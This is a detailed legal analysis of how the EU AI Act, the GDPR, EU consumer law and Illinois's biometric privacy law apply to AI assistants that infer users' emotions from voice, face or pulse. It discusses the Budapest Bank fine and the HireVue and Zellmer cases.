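The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until 2028. Most of its rules depend on what an AI system is for, and emotion recognition is one of the purposes it names. It does not regulate cameras, microphones or pulse readings as such. An assistant that only measures a pulse can therefore fall under quite different rules from one that uses it to detect anger.

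The Act gives duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional capacity. A company can be both.

### What counts as emotion recognition

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The most detailed official interpretation of this definition is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but it does not appear to have done so yet. Even the final version will not be binding, because only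 the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Lawyers at Jones Day, in *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), still expect regulators to use it as a benchmark.

The Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Unlike EU data protection law, it does not limit the term to data that can identify a person, so the definition applies whether or not the assistant has identified the speaker. The European Commission lists voice, eye tracking, heartbeats and electrocardiograms among the relevant characteristics. A pulse taken from a video of a face would almost certainly count, and pupil size probably would too.

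Under the Act, software that infers emotions from someone's typing rhythm uses biometric data, but software that infers them from the content of the text does not. A voice assistant that transcribes speech and infers the user's mood from the transcript alone is therefore arguably outside the definition of an emotion recognition system. Yet in the study of phone recordings by Koch and colleagues, transcripts predicted contentment much better than tone of voice did, so the Act may leave out the more informative signal.

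The Commission reads "emotions or intentions" broadly. The Act's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, give examples such as happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, but the list is not exhaustive. Under the draft, software that detects an angry attitude is recognising emotion, so a company cannot avoid the rules by calling an emotion an attitude. The word "intentions" matters for commercial uses, because software that predicts from a user's voice whether she is about to buy something is probably inferring an intention.

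The definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it doesn't cover a camera that detects a drowsy driver or a system that detects that someone is sick. It also excludes readily apparent expressions, such as a smile, a frown or a raised voice, as long as the system only notes them. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile, but software that concludes from a smile that a newsreader is happy is recognising emotion.

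The recitals do not classify stress as either an emotion or a physical state, and the draft's chapter on emotion recognition does not mention it. Stress probably counts as an emotion in most cases, because the Commission wants a broad reading and excitement, which is on the official list, has much the same bodily signs. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on banned practices, employers also cannot use the exception for medical or safety reasons for general monitoring of stress levels, and they would not need an exception if monitoring stress were not emotion recognition. The argument for treating stress as a physical state like fatigue is that it changes heart rate and hormones, and a watch can score it without asking how the wearer feels.

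The wording of the result may still matter. "Your pulse is 15 beats above your usual rate" describes the body, while "you seem stressed" describes a state of mind. A company could show users a "body load" score and privately use it to decide when to reassure them. Regulators would probably treat that label as they would "attitude" and look at how the system uses the score.

### Bans, notices and high-risk duties

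Four sets of rules bear on an assistant that reads its user's emotions:

| Rule | Where it applies | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions | Workplaces and education | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Everywhere | 2 February 2025 |
| Notice to people exposed to emotion recognition | Everywhere | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | Wherever it is not banned | 2 December 2027 |

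The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibitions, including a ban on inferring emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. The same assistant may therefore be lawful in a kitchen and unlawful in an office. An employer that gives staff an assistant that softens its tone when they sound frustrated is probably breaking the law. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for emotion, but the software must exclude the voice of the employee on the same line. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

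The ban on manipulation does not mention emotions or sensors. A system breaks it only if all of these conditions hold:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- It aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- Someone therefore makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
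- That decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

The company need not have intended to distort anyone's behaviour if its practice had that effect. The harm condition is much harder to meet, although the recitals allow for harm that builds up over time. A related ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, and it does not list passing states such as stress as vulnerabilities.

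The rule on notices is the only one of the four that clearly applies to ordinary emotion recognition at home today. Deployers must tell people that an emotion recognition system is operating on them. The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) allow the notice to be text, an icon or spoken words, but require it by the time of first exposure, which in an interactive session means at least once at the start. A line in the terms of use or deep in a menu is not enough. The duty also covers analysis of a recording after the call, and it extends to everyone exposed, including children and, for example, a flatmate on speakerphone whose voice the assistant analyses.

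The notice can be very short. The deployer does not have to explain why it reads emotions or whether it uses the data for anything else, although data protection law requires it to explain some of this. The Commission's example is a pop-up before a computer game which tells players that the game records their faces and captures their emotions. A user who sees one line at the start of a call will not know when her tone of voice changes an answer or triggers an offer. Wei and colleagues, who tested a chatbot that sensed users' pulse and pupils, wanted a visible sign whenever the readings affected a reply. A deployer that gives no notice risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

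Outside workplaces and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their data, provide for human oversight, register the system in an EU database and state its accuracy in the instructions. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a provider could in principle sell an inaccurate detector as long as it disclosed the accuracy. But the duty to use suitable data could leave detectors trained on a handful of actors open to legal challenge.

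These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them by sixteen months because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had finished only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The delay in standards matters more for emotion recognition than for most high-risk uses, because a provider that follows official standards may assess its own emotion recognition system. Without those standards, an outside body has to assess it.

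Products already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only once their design changes significantly, so a smartwatch could remain exempt for years. Assistants would probably lose the exemption sooner because companies often replace the underlying model, though it is unclear how different a new model has to be to count as a significant change.

The Act also exempts high-risk systems that do only minor tasks, such as sorting documents for a human to assess. This exemption will rarely apply here because it excludes profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics, and inferring a person's mood is almost always profiling.

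### When a general assistant has the purpose of reading emotions

The Act looks to the provider's "intended purpose", which regulators work out from the provider's instructions, advertising, public statements and technical documents. An assistant that can recognise emotion in a voice therefore does not necessarily have that purpose in law. In the draft, AI companions are not high-risk merely because they are companions, but they may be if their providers intend them to recognise emotions from voice or video calls.

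Most general assistants have no such stated purpose, and their makers present them as useful for almost anything. Under the general principles in the European Commission's draft, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable.

Taken literally, this would make almost every assistant with a voice mode a high-risk emotion recognition system unless its documents rule that use out. Bartelds and colleagues found that leading voice models can recognise crying or fear when asked, so the use is feasible. OpenAI's published rules forbid inferring emotions at work and in education, but apparently not at home. A regulator could also cite the company's 2024 promotional demonstration, in which ChatGPT judged a researcher's mood from his face.

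This reading is hard to reconcile with the Act, which defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends. A company that never mentions emotion recognition does not clearly intend it. But if silence were always a defence, a company could sell an assistant that people widely use to read emotions and avoid the high-risk duties by not mentioning that use. A court could take a middle position and count silence against a provider only when its product recognises emotions well or its design encourages people to use it that way.

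A provider cannot solve the problem just by excluding a use in its terms, because the Commission would disregard the exclusion if the company's examples or marketing promoted that use. Even a sincere exclusion might require the assistant to refuse a user who is practising for a job interview and asks whether she sounds nervous.

Developers' own instructions to a model may give regulators better evidence of its purpose than marketing does. In the tests by Bartelds and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues, models mostly ignored signs of emotion until the researchers told them to use those signs. If a developer instructs an assistant to speak more gently whenever the user sounds upset, that instruction is written evidence of the purpose. A developer that gives someone else's general system a high-risk purpose also takes on the provider's duties for the result.

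### Who gives the notice at home

A person who uses an assistant at home for private purposes has no duties as a deployer. Only deployers must notify people about emotion recognition, so if the company that runs the assistant is its provider but not a deployer, no one has to notify the user. The company would still have to make clear that the user is talking to an AI system, because that duty falls on providers.

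The European Commission's July guidelines support both answers. They define a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control over it. In their computer game example, someone has to warn the player, and that can hardly be the player. But if someone uses an AI tool to make a fake picture of their family for a Christmas card, the Commission regards that person as the user of the tool, and the duty to label the picture does not apply because the use is private.

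The examples are consistent if the deployer is whoever decided to use the system for that purpose. A user who asks "how do I sound?" has chosen to have her emotions read and hardly needs a notice. If the company programs the assistant to adapt to everyone's tone, the company has made the choice and should count as the deployer as well as the provider. Under this reading, a notice would be required when users would not otherwise know that their emotions were being read. The reading is sensible, but the only emotion notice among the Commission's examples is for the computer game, so it is unclear how the Commission would treat an assistant at home.

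Who counts as the deployer also affects who enforces the notice rule. The amended Act gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole authority over assistants that a company builds on its own model, such as ChatGPT. The Office can enforce the notice rule against such a company only if the company is also the deployer. National authorities supervise an app maker that builds its assistant on another firm's model, unless the app is part of a very large online platform.

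### The four test uses

For an adult using an assistant at home, and assuming that the company counts as the deployer of features it turns on itself, the rules probably apply as follows:

| Test use | Emotion recognition? | Notice | High-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse reading on request | No | Not for a number alone | Only if it sorts users by health or is a regulated medical device |
| Shorter answers for a tired user | No | Unclear | Probably not |
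| Softer tone for a frustrated user | Yes, if it uses the voice | Yes | Yes |
| Offer timed to a stressed user | Probably | Probably | Probably |

A pulse reading could count as biometric categorisation, though not as emotion recognition. Biometric categorisation means using people's biometric data to assign them to categories, and it is high-risk when the category reveals something sensitive, including health. The European Commission gives the example of a system that infers disease from the way patients walk and sorts them into early and advanced stages. An assistant that says "Your heart rate is abnormally high" arguably categorises the user by health, whereas one that says only "About 72 beats per minute" does not. The company might therefore take on high-risk duties if its assistant adds such a comment to be helpful.

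A pulse feature can also become high-risk as a medical device. If the company sells it for diagnosis or patient monitoring, EU medical device law will usually require an outside assessment, and the software then counts as high-risk under the AI Act from 2 August 2028. A wellness feature without a medical purpose avoids this, much as it does in the United States.

Tiredness is a physical state, so shortening answers for a tired user is not emotion recognition. It is less clear whether it is biometric categorisation. The Commission's examples involve lasting traits such as age, gender and ethnic origin, or the stage of a disease, and temporary tiredness is not much like those. If "tired" did count as a category, the company would have to notify users, because the notice rule also covers categories that are not sensitive. The feature would be high-risk only if tiredness were also information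 about health. The Commission's guidance on drowsy driver detection suggests it is not, since it says such systems are not high-risk. The rules may therefore not require notice for a user whose replies get shorter without explanation, though that user may need it most.

The assistant that softens its tone for a frustrated user is the clearest case of emotion recognition. It closely resembles two of the Commission's own examples, call-centre software that judges from customers' voices whether they are angry, and a smartwatch that monitors its wearer's mood and suggests how to improve it. Both are high-risk, even though the watch shows its results only to the wearer. In tests by Luo and colleagues, voice models missed mild frustration and judged mostly by the words, but that would be a weak defence. The definition depends on a system's purpose, so a system meant to detect frustration counts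 as emotion recognition even if it fails.

A company could try to shield the stress-timed offer from the Act by using separate programs to measure the pulse, score the voice and choose when to show the offer. The Commission would assess the programs together if they serve one high-risk purpose. Even if a court decided that stress was a physical state, software that used bodily signals to judge whether someone was ready to buy would probably be inferring an intention.

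The ban on manipulation would rarely stop that offer, because the Act considers harm to individuals and the company gains from small effects on very many people. In the invented figures from the previous section, timing by stress raised the success rate from 4.2% to 4.6%, or four extra sales for every 1,000 offers. An authority with the company's records might be able to show that those four people would not otherwise have bought. But if the upgrade costs €20 a month, each has lost little, and it would be hard to call that significant harm. An assistant that offered loans or gambling credit to the same stressed user every night would come much closer to breaking the ban.

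### Too narrow or too broad

In a 2021 joint opinion, the EU's data protection authorities called for a much wider ban on using AI to infer emotions, with exceptions for purposes such as health. Civil society groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, also campaigned for a general ban. Much of their criticism of the final Act concerned police and border authorities, which the ban leaves out, but the argument extends to private homes. The Commission itself warns in the draft that emotion recognition has limited reliability and does not generalise well, and a tool that is too unreliable to use on employees at work is no more reliable when used on them at home.

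Defenders of the distinction usually argue that employees and students cannot easily refuse, whereas consumers can switch the feature off or choose another product. That is a good reason to treat them differently, but it depends on consumers knowing about the feature. A notice at the start of a call partly informs them, but the high-risk duties, which might show whether the feature works, do not apply for another year.

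The opposite objection is that the definition covers products that pose little danger. The smartwatch mood monitor would face much the same duties as a system that scans a concert crowd for aggression, even though its wearers bought it to track their own mood and may be the only people to see the results. An assistant that detects distress so that it can respond kindly would also be high-risk, while one that used the same user's typed messages to work out when she was most likely to spend money would not count as an emotion recognition system. The objection is strongest when the user asked for the reading and controls the result, and weaker when the company keeps the reading or acts on it.

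Both objections arise because the Act's definition depends on the source of the information. Apart from the ban on manipulation, very little in these rules depends on what the company does with that information. A rule based on how the company uses it would treat the watch more lightly and the timed offer more strictly, whatever sensor each one relied on.

### Consumer law on manipulation

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is closer to a rule about use. It bans practices that distort consumers' economic decisions, and it does not require significant harm. A practice is aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. When judging this, authorities consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance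 serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The Commission's 2021 guidance gives the example of a trader who learns that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood and times emotional advertisements accordingly.

The fourth test use is very similar, and consumer law is probably a better tool against it than the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Consumer law already applies, it covers words as well as biometric data, and a €20 purchase is enough to trigger it. The same guidance treats continuing to use a service as an economic decision, so the directive might also cover companion apps that use guilt to keep people from leaving. However, ordinary stress may not be a serious enough circumstance, and a consumer authority has to discover the practice before it can act, which is difficult when the offer appears during a private conversation.

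The Commission is preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalisation. It held a public consultation between July and October 2025, and its 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of that year. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, which often takes two years or more, and companies usually get more time to comply. For the next few years, an authority that wants to stop a company from timing offers to stressed users will have to rely on the 2005 directive and data protection law.

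## Budapest Bank and European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to almost any use of information about an identifiable person. It covers moods inferred from typed words as well as from the voice, and an authority can enforce it without showing significant harm. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority used it against Budapest Bank, whose software ranked callers by how angry they sounded.

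### What the bank did

Budapest Bank recorded all its customer service calls. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, published the Hungarian authority's summary of the case as *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Every night, software searched the new recordings for keywords and guessed each caller's emotional state. It then sorted customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry, and employees used the list to choose whom to call back. The system kept the results with the recordings for 45 days. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022), the software also measured silences, interruptions, and the speed, volume and tone of speech.

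The bank's privacy notice mentioned quality control and complaint prevention but not voice analysis. The bank said that telling callers about the software would have made the introduction to each call too long. Callers also had no way to object, and the bank knew this when it planned the system.

The authority learned of the software during another investigation and opened its own in 2021. On 8 February 2022 it fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000, for breaching eleven provisions of the GDPR. It also ordered the bank to stop analysing customers' emotions unless it could make the practice lawful, and gave it 60 days to comply.

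Lawyers give different impressions of whether the decision survived in court. Liber and Bereczki (2025), in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*, write that a court upheld it. They don't name the bank, but the fine and the facts match. *GDPR Enforcement in Hungary* (2025), by another law firm, CMS, lists the fine as still the country's highest and remarks that companies have appealed the highest fines "quite successfully", but doesn't give the outcome for this fine.

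### The bank's legal basis

A company needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. Three matter most for an assistant: the person's consent, a contract with the person that requires the use, and the company's legitimate interest. The last lets a company use the data without asking, but only if the use is necessary for a genuine interest that the person's interests and rights do not outweigh.

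Budapest Bank relied on its legitimate interest in keeping customers and running its call centre efficiently. The authority found that the bank had never properly weighed this interest against those of its customers. It also doubted that the software could identify emotions accurately. According to DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case resulting in a record GDPR fine* (2022), the authority considered such analysis acceptable only in rare situations, such as some patient treatment, where the benefits outweigh the possible harm.

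Accuracy matters because a tool that does not achieve its purpose can hardly be necessary for it. A list of callers flagged as angry might still be useful to a call centre even if most of them were not angry, but the authority would ask whether that usefulness justified analysing every caller's voice.

It is less clear whether any company could rely on legitimate interest to analyse emotion in a voice. Technology's Legal Edge, a DLA Piper blog, reports the authority's view that only freely given, informed consent can justify such analysis. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI voice recording analysis* treats that view as a hint and stresses that the authority did not rule AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself. On CMS's reading, a company that told callers in advance and let them opt out might still have an argument for legitimate interest.

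An assistant company has less legal freedom than the bank had, because the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 also applies. The directive requires consent for accessing information on a user's device, unless the access is strictly necessary for a service the user explicitly requested. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021) apply this rule to speech that an assistant collects through a phone or smart speaker. The EDPB concludes that a company should normally get consent for anything beyond carrying out the user's request, since relying on legitimate interest could undermine the directive. The guidelines do not settle how the directive would apply to an assistant that processed speech on the device.

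### Purpose, objection and risk

A company that collects data for one purpose may reuse it without consent only for a compatible purpose. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the purposes are linked, what the person would expect, how sensitive the data is and what the consequences might be. *Is There No New Thing Under The Sun* (2025), by the Hungarian law firm Szecskay, gives the example of people who supply health data so that software can warn them of disease. Using the same data to set their insurance premiums would probably be incompatible. A user who turns on her camera to show an assistant a broken tap would have a similar complaint if the company also estimated her pulse.

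People can object to a use of their data that rests on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If the purpose is direct marketing, it must always stop. Lewis Silkin reports that the authority classed the bank's analysis as marketing because satisfying customers was a way of keeping them. By the same reasoning, an assistant that reads a user's mood to stop her cancelling a subscription is doing marketing. But CMS points out that an objection is useless once a brief analysis is over. An assistant can analyse a sentence in a moment, so the right offers little protection unless users get a warning and an off switch before the call.

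The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any use of data that is likely to create a high risk. Budapest Bank carried one out and concluded that the risk was high, but it did not put into practice the safeguards it listed, which were information for callers and a right to object. The EDPB thinks voice assistants very likely need an assessment too.

A separate rule restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. According to Lewis Silkin, the authority treated the bank's ranking as an automated decision even though employees chose whom to call. However, the authority did not find that the bank had breached this rule. An assistant usually acts without an employee in between, so whether the rule applied would depend on how significant the effect was. Automatically refusing someone credit would be significant enough, but giving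 them a shorter answer would not.

### Why emotions can escape the special categories

The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, including data about health, sexual orientation and political opinions, and biometric data used to identify someone uniquely. The list does not mention emotions. Companies may not use special category data unless an exemption applies, and for an assistant the most likely exemption is explicit consent.

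The EDPB calls voice data inherently biometric, but it belongs to the specially protected categories of personal data only when a company uses it to identify the speaker. Likewise, a photograph of a face becomes specially protected biometric data only when software uses it to recognise the person. Software that detects anger in a caller's voice without identifying the caller therefore uses no specially protected biometric data. If it stores the anger score under the caller's account, the score is personal data but may still fall outside the special categories. The Hungarian authority did not find that Budapest Bank had breached the article on special categories.

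This leads to an odd result for assistants that learn a user's normal voice. A shared kitchen speaker would have to recognise who was talking before it could compare her voice with her earlier speech, which is biometric identification and requires explicit consent. An assistant on a personal phone could assume that the account holder was speaking and so avoid that requirement, although the emotional reading would be equally intimate.

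Physiological readings are more likely to get special protection as health data. The GDPR defines health data as data about physical or mental health that reveals something about a person's health status, and its recitals include a person's "physiological or biomedical state", whatever the source. Read literally, that covers a pulse. In 2015, under the law before the GDPR, the EDPB's predecessor took the narrower view that a single pulse reading that was not extreme, with no information about age or sex, revealed nothing about health. An assistant often knows the user's age and can collect readings for months, so a record of them would probably count as health data even under that view.

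### What counts when the company only guesses

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has interpreted personal data and the special categories broadly. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about an accountancy candidate's exam script, it held that opinions and assessments about a person can be personal data. An assistant's guess that a user is frustrated is therefore personal data about her, even if she is calm, and she can generally ask for a copy.

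Later rulings dealt with sensitive facts that can be deduced from ordinary ones. Lithuania required some public officials and heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their interests, and published the declarations online with their partners' names. In *OT* (2022) the Court held that publishing a partner's name can indirectly reveal sexual orientation, and that the special protection then applies. In a 2023 case about Meta's collection of data from other websites, it added that the protection applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company was not trying to obtain it. *Lindenapotheke* (2024) concerned a German pharmacy that sold medicines through Amazon. The Court held that customers' orders were health data, even for medicines that needed no prescription and that the customer might have bought for someone else.

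If an assistant infers depression from a flat voice, the result is probably health data even when the inference is wrong, so the assistant's maker cannot defend itself by arguing that the detector is unreliable. The rulings do not turn every emotion into health data, however, because being annoyed by a late train reveals no illness. Stress is harder to classify, because one high reading may mean very little but a year of them could suggest an anxiety disorder or burnout.

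If the Court's reasoning had no limit, nearly every call would contain health data, since anyone may cough. The EDPB's guidelines focus on what the assistant does with the speech. Their examples of special-category data in a voice assistant include a medical appointment in the user's calendar and a command to an app that tracks ovulation. The case for treating a cough as health data is much weaker if the assistant ignores the cough than if it counts it.

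### Consent to a call and consent to a reading

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. For special categories of data, consent must also be explicit, for example a "yes" to a clear question. A user who taps the video button agrees only to a video call. The EDPB says that using voice data for sentiment analysis or health assessment goes far beyond what users reasonably expect. It notes that a voice sample contains signs of stress whether or not anyone analyses them, and it wants companies to tell users which aspects of the recording they process. A company seeking consent for several purposes should offer a separate choice for each.

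For an adult who opens a video chat at home, the four test uses probably come out like this:

| Test use | Does opening the chat cover it? | What the company probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse reading on request | No, though the request covers much of it | Explicit consent, if the reading is health data |
| Shorter answers for a tired user | No | A separate opt-in |
| Softer tone for a frustrated user | Not if software scores the emotion | A separate opt-in |
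| Offer timed to a stressed user | No | A separate opt-in for marketing, probably explicit |

When a user asks for her pulse, reading it is necessary for the service she requested, so the company could normally rely on its contract with her. But a contract does not exempt the company from the ban on processing special categories of data. The assistant can get her explicit consent, which is an exemption, by explaining that it will estimate her pulse from the video and asking her to confirm. The company should then delete the reading unless it has a valid reason to keep it.

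Adapting to a user's tiredness or frustration is personalisation, which the EDPB accepts as part of the contract in some cases. It considers how the company promotes the service, what an average user expects, and whether the service would work without the personalisation. A general assistant can answer questions without judging whether the user is sleepy, so the contract is a weak legal basis for making that judgement. It would be a stronger basis for an app that people buy because it adapts to their mood.

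The case of the frustrated user is harder because an assistant may need a request's tone to understand it. "Great, thanks" can be sincere or sarcastic, and an assistant that notices the sarcasm is arguably interpreting what the user said, which the contract covers. Producing a frustration score, storing it or using it later goes beyond interpretation. A regulator would find it hard to draw this line inside a single neural network, and the developer's instructions to the model may again be the best evidence of which side a system falls on.

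The EDPB never regards profiling for advertising as something the user requested, so the timed offer always needs consent. A company cannot avoid this requirement by refusing video calls to anyone who declines, since consent is unlikely to be freely given if a service depends on agreeing to processing the service does not need. The user also cannot consent for other people. The guidelines require companies to inform everyone whose voice the assistant processes, including visitors and people who set it off by accident. For children under 16, a parent must normally give the consent, though individual countries can lower that age to 13.

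### Regulators since the case

In April 2025 the Dutch data protection authority opened a consultation on emotion recognition outside work and education, which covered consumer devices and signals such as heart rate, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on societal use of emotion Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The authority's report in July discussed voice analysis by customer services, smartwatches that measure stress and chatbots that recognise emotions to seem more empathetic, according to the trade magazine Security Management's *AP waarschuwt voor inzetten AI bij herkennen van emoties*. MLex's *Using AI for emotion recognition is 'risky,' Dutch privacy regulator warns* (2025) reports that the authority called the technology "dubious and risky" and its assumptions about emotions controversial. The authority called for strict regulation but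 did not find that any company had broken the law.

Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, with the same gap for emotions. Its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned in 2022 that emotion analysis was immature and might never work. In its June 2025 strategy on AI and biometrics, the office called for a high bar for systems that infer emotions or intentions from people's bodies or behaviour.

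### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. This proposal is separate from the regulation that postponed parts of the AI Act. A leaked early draft would have limited most special categories to data that directly reveals something sensitive, which would have undone much of the Court's case law on inference. The Commission dropped that change before publishing the proposal.

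The published text would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI systems, provided they weigh people's interests and give them an unconditional right to object. It would also narrow the definition of personal data, so that information would not count as personal for a company with no reasonable means of identifying the person. In February 2026 the EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor urged lawmakers to reject that change. The European Parliament and the member states were then still working on their positions, and the amendments cannot take effect until both agree.

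Even if the amendments passed unchanged, they would do little for the test uses. An assistant company with user accounts knows whose data it holds, and the proposal keeps the requirement to get consent where other laws demand it. The proposal would add an exemption for sensitive data that ends up in an AI system despite the company's efforts to keep it out. A feature built to read a user's pulse collects that data on purpose, so the exemption would not cover it.

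## Illinois's biometric privacy law

The Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008), known as BIPA, lets people whose face or voice a company has scanned without permission sue the company themselves, rather than wait for a regulator to act. The state's Supreme Court held in 2019 that they need not show any harm beyond the violation. When the law was passed, companies had begun testing fingerprint payment in Chicago shops and school cafeterias, and legislators worried about identity theft, because people can change a stolen social security number but not a stolen fingerprint. BIPA therefore protects measurements that identify people and does not mention emotions.

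### What the law requires

The law protects a closed list of "biometric identifiers": retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It also protects "biometric information", meaning anything based on an identifier and used to identify someone. Photographs and physical descriptions, such as eye colour, are not identifiers.

Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be an electronic signature. It must publish a schedule for destroying the data and generally needs consent to share it. Selling or otherwise profiting from the data is illegal even with consent. Unlike the GDPR, BIPA does not require consent to be freely given, and an employer can make signing the release a condition of the job.

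A successful plaintiff can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or actual losses if greater, plus legal costs. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan was a new violation. At $1,000 a scan, a company whose assistant unlawfully scanned a user's face in one video call a day would have risked $365,000 a year for that user alone, although the court said judges could award less.

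The legislature responded in August 2024 by limiting each person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier in the same way. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, applied the limit to cases already pending (Sidley, *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively*, 2026). The limit applies to each identifier separately, so a company whose assistant collected both a voiceprint and a face scan might have to pay each user twice.

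The total can still be very large. In November 2025 a judge let Illinois users of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa sue as a class over voiceprints. *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025), a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, put the class at 1.2 million people. At $1,000 each, they could claim $1.2 billion.

### Two readings of the list

Pulse, pupil size and vocal stress are not on BIPA's list of biometric identifiers. But software that estimates a pulse from video must first find and track the face, often by locating points around the eyes, nose and mouth. Software that scores emotion from expressions maps the face in the same way. Whether BIPA applies therefore depends mostly on whether this mapping is a "scan of face geometry", and whether measuring a voice produces a "voiceprint".

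On the broad reading, a scan of face geometry is an identifier because the statute lists it, whatever the company uses it for. Supporters point out that the legislature included "used to identify an individual" in the definition of biometric information but not in the definition of identifiers.

Under the narrow reading, the law covers a scan only if it can identify someone, because that is what "identifier" means. A face map used only to locate the cheeks would fall outside the law. This reading better fits the legislature's concern about identity theft, but it would also let a company map a user's face in every call, without asking, to judge her mood.

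Measuring a pupil's size relative to the iris raises the same question about the term "iris scan". Iris recognition needs a detailed image of the iris's texture, usually with at least 100 pixels across the iris. A typical webcam captures far fewer, so on the narrow reading the measurement is probably not an iris scan.

### Faces: HireVue and Facebook

HireVue sells software that lets employers record video interviews with job applicants and, optionally, score them. In *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc.*, six applicants from Illinois sued the company, alleging that facial expressions could make up 29% of a candidate's score and that the software had to collect facial geometry to assess those expressions.

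In February 2024 a federal judge in Chicago refused to dismiss most of the claims in *Deyerler v. HireVue*. He let the claim about facial geometry proceed because the statute lists face geometry. He dismissed the claim that HireVue had profited from the applicants' data, reasoning that HireVue had sold its software, not the data.

The ruling supports the broad reading only weakly. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so he did not decide what the software measured. HireVue had also stated that only one of the six had taken an interview with the scoring feature. The judge rejected another motion to dismiss in late 2025, but the remaining applicants dropped the suit in January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reports. No court ruled on whether reading an expression means scanning face geometry.

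A case about Facebook gives the clearest support for the narrow reading. Clayton Zellmer had never used the site, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's software turned each face into a string of numbers called a "face signature", compared it with stored templates of users who had turned on face recognition, and then deleted the signature within a fraction of a second.

In June 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta, without a trial. *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024) held that even a type of scan listed in BIPA falls outside the law if it cannot identify a person, and that Meta's evidence showed the signatures could not. Zellmer pointed out that the software could predict age and gender from the signatures, but the court answered that neither trait identifies an individual. The signatures also included the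 face's position in the picture, which did not change the court's conclusion. By this reasoning, a pulse program that only draws a box around a face is probably outside BIPA too, and labeling a user "stressed" identifies them even less than labeling them "female" does.

This decision came at a later stage than the HireVue ruling and rested on evidence, so it is the stronger precedent, but it does not bind Illinois courts. Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that the Ninth Circuit is not usually seen as the leading authority on an Illinois statute. An Illinois federal court did reach a similar result the same month, dismissing a suit over software that the social network X used to detect nude images. Duane Morris' *Illinois Federal Court Rejects Class Action* (2024) reports that the software made a digital signature of each photograph, and that this signature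 could not be used to re-identify the man who sued.

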